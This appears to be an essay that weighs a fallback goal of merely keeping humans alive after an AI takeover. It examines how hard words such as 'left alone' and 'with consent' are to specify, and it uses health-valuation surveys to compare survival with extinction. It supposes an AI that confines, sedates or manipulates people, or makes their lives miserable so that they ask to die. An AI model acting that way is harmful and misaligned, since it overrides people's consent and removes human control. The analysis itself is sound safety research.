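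People born in the breeding enclosure would never have known anything else, which raises the further question of whether they would be deprived. Nagel considers whether a limit that is normal for a species can be a misfortune, and notes that blindness isn't one for a mole. He is inclined to think that death can be a misfortune even though it is normal, because six months of agony before dying would be just as unpleasant if it happened to everyone. By the same reasoning, the tenth generation in the enclosure would still be deprived. But he also says that missing a possibility must stop counting as a misfortune once the possibility is remote enough, and he doesn't say how remote that is.

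### What each added word would cost

"Awake" is probably the simplest requirement to add, because a capable AI will already keep track of whether people are conscious. The designers would still have to say how often people should be awake, or the AI could wake everybody for only a minute a year. They could require people to be awake about as much as they were before the takeover. This takes few extra bits to specify, because the AI's world model already contains a detailed record of how people lived.

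"Not confined" is nearly as natural. If the police lock Anna in a cell, an AI that models her town has to represent this, since she won't collect her post or turn up for work. The difficult cases involve the size of the enclosure and the reason for staying in it. A toddler in a playpen and a patient in quarantine are both confined, and most people approve. Someone might also stay in an unlocked building because the AI has persuaded them that the air outside is poisonous. Comparison with the past helps here too, though it would keep today's prisoners in prison. It would also allow the AI to keep humanity on Earth for ever, because almost nobody could leave in the 2020s.

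"Left alone" may be the most promising addition, because it concerns causes and effects, which an AI has to understand anyway. One participant in the exchange between Christiano and Soares suggested that the simplest version of kindness is strict non-intervention, in which the AI sets aside some resources for people and their surroundings, then lets them carry on indefinitely. Critch tried to make part of this idea exact by proposing rules about boundaries. An AI that left people alone wouldn't sedate them, lock them up or breed them, and nobody would have to give it a theory of the good life.

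The phrase needs a baseline, though, so someone has to list what the AI must leave in place, including the sunlight. The phrase also suits a goal of not killing better than a goal of preventing every death, since the latter gives the AI reasons to interfere. An AI that has taken control might also fear that people would build a rival. It would then want an exception for research it considered dangerous, and that exception could be very large.

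The phrase "with their consent" would do the most good and is the hardest to specify. Refusal is fairly easy to recognise, since people say no, struggle or run away, but consent also requires that the person understands the choice and that nobody has put improper pressure on them. Specifying it means deciding how much they must understand and which pressures are improper. A salesman, a priest and a worried parent all try to change people's minds, and societies have different rules for each. An AI that could predict the effect of every sentence might get people to agree to almost anything without lying.

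Some of these words are much harder to specify than others, so the dilemma is more serious for some than for others. Value content is hard to specify only if the AI's world model lacks it. The phrase "as people lived before the takeover" covers an enormous number of human choices, but a short pointer can pick them out. The designers would still have to decide which features of that life the AI should preserve, since it included harms such as malaria.

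### Lives that people rate below death

Health is the most quantified addition to plain survival, because health services have to compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that improve it. Many use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with five levels of severity for each. This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

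Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults by a method called time trade-off. In its standard form, people compare ten years in a poor state of health with a shorter life in full health. If x healthy years seem just as good, the state's value is

x/10

If a state seems worse than death, the interviewer puts ten healthy years in front of it and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as the whole twenty. The value is then

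(x − 10)/10

The worst state on the questionnaire combines extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression with being unable to walk, wash, dress or carry out usual activities. Its value was −0.567. Under the second formula, this means people would give up more than five and a half healthy years to avoid spending ten years in that state afterwards.

In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) compared this set of values with two older ones, using health surveys of people in private households.

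| Set of values | Worst state | Adults in England who scored below zero |
|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels of severity, from the 1990s | −0.594 | 1.5% (2014 survey) |
| England, five levels, 2018 | −0.285 | 0.7% (2017 survey) |
| UK, five levels, 2026 | −0.567 | 1.2% (2017 survey) |

The last two rows use the same 7,169 people's questionnaire answers and differ only in the values attached to those answers. Half a percentage point of eight billion people would be 40 million. The share of possible health states valued below zero depends even more on the method. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), which produced the England values, puts it at 5.1%, compared with over a third under the UK values from the 1990s.

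A rough description of how the public values health is nonetheless short. The 2018 study used a model with 20 parameters to give a value to all 3,125 states. At three decimal places, each parameter takes about 10 bits, so the whole scale takes about 200 bits, or about 25 typed characters. Designers could easily specify that much. They would struggle to choose between scales that give different answers, because no fact about bodies determines which is right. The questionnaire also has no question about freedom, so a fit prisoner in a pleasant cell might score quite well.

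Many people would reject some kinds of survival. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, 53.6% of those asked to think about an adult's health could imagine a state so bad that they would prefer immediate death. Most described a vegetative state or severe brain damage. Yet 23.1% of the same group considered the worst state on an older, three-level health questionnaire better than being dead. An AI couldn't find a single line between acceptable survival and a fate worse than death, because people draw it in different places.

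People's views about which states they would want to live in also change with time and circumstances. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* found that, for five of seven states, about 30% of elderly people changed their minds between two interviews about whether they would want to live in that state. British respondents in *Does context matter?* rated 12.2% of health states worse than death when given no context, but 24.6% when they imagined having three months to live and little support.

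Much of the evidence comes from people imagining conditions they have never experienced. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 180 seriously ill hospital patients to compare various disabilities with death, and a majority rated incontinence as no better than dying. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, one of the researchers warns against taking this literally, because people asked about one symptom tend to think of nothing else, and they underestimate how well they would adapt. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* also cautions that people who call a condition worse than death may not mean that doctors should let patients in that condition die.

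These warnings suggest that captivity or disability might be more bearable than people expect, which favours the defenders. Actual patients also tend to score above zero. In the 2017 survey, people who described their own health as very bad averaged 0.243 on the new UK values. The warnings are less reassuring about extreme pain, and no survey has covered life in a facility that an AI designed.

### Compared with extinction

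Defenders of the fallback can reply that they propose survival only as a minimum, for cases where alignment has failed and everyone would otherwise die. If Nagel is right about comas, permanent sedation is roughly as bad as extinction, so an AI that sedated everyone would gain little from the fallback, but the result would not be much worse than extinction. Captivity in tolerable conditions would be better than extinction for most people.

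The argument fails if enough of the possible outcomes are worse than death. Suppose that a survival goal leads to a decent life with probability p and to a terrible one otherwise. Take 0.891, the average for adults in England on the new UK values, as the value of a decent year, and −0.567 as the value of a terrible one. Counting extinction as 0, survival is the better bet if

0.891p > 0.567(1 − p)

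which means that p has to be above about 39%. The result is very sensitive to the worst case. Time trade-off in this form can't produce a value below −1, however awful the state. If the terrible outcome were really worth −10, p would have to be above 92%. If it were a dreamless sleep worth 0, any chance of a decent life would be enough.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to think the terrible outcomes are unlikely. It argues that powerful groups have usually mistreated weaker ones to get something from them. Animals on factory farms, for example, suffer because farmers want cheap meat and eggs. A superintelligent AI would have no use for people, and once it was secure it could look after them with a small share of its resources, so it would have no practical reason to make them miserable.

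That is a good argument about an AI that cares about people for their own sake. It is weaker for an AI that wants a large number of living humans, because that AI does have a use for them. Like the farmer, it would produce what it values with as few resources as possible, and its goal would not include how those humans feel. A weak wish to keep existing people alive creates less pressure to economize in this way.

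In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thinks it unlikely but possible that AIs would actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. He mentions that an AI might hurt people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, which would probably be worse than killing them. A goal of keeping people alive would not prevent this, because such a threat works only while its victims are alive.

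The goal of keeping everyone alive could also prevent people from escaping suffering by dying. People with unbearable illnesses can often refuse treatment, but an AI with this goal has a reason to overrule them. The designers could make an exception for people who ask to die, but if the AI would rather have the resources those people use, the exception gives it a motive to make their lives bad enough that they ask. The designers would then have to exclude requests that the AI had brought about, which again requires an account of free and informed consent.

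If Anyone Builds It disputes the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard even a comfortable terrarium as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have filled the stars with life. But that is no reason to prefer extinction to a terrarium, since extinction loses the stars too. Their more damaging objection is that an AI is unlikely to build a decent terrarium, which lowers p. They argue that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems, so an AI would have to want exactly that outcome to produce it.

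Christiano's argument that an AI could consult people gives some reason to expect a higher p. He points out that when people try to respect someone else's preferences, they usually think about autonomy and self-determination rather than first working out an ideal life for that person. An AI that had picked up this kind of concern would be unlikely to lock people in rooms while they begged it to stop. Pets are a less comforting precedent, because owners who love their dogs and spend a lot of money on them still have them neutered and take them to the vet when they plainly object. Christiano has in mind creatures that can explain their objections, and dogs can't, but a sufficiently superior AI might take human objections about as seriously as owners take a dog's.

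His argument is also about a different motive from the one that made the fallback look simple. An AI that cares about Anna has a reason to listen when she says she wants to leave, but an AI that only wants her to be alive has no such reason and could truthfully answer that she is safer where she is.
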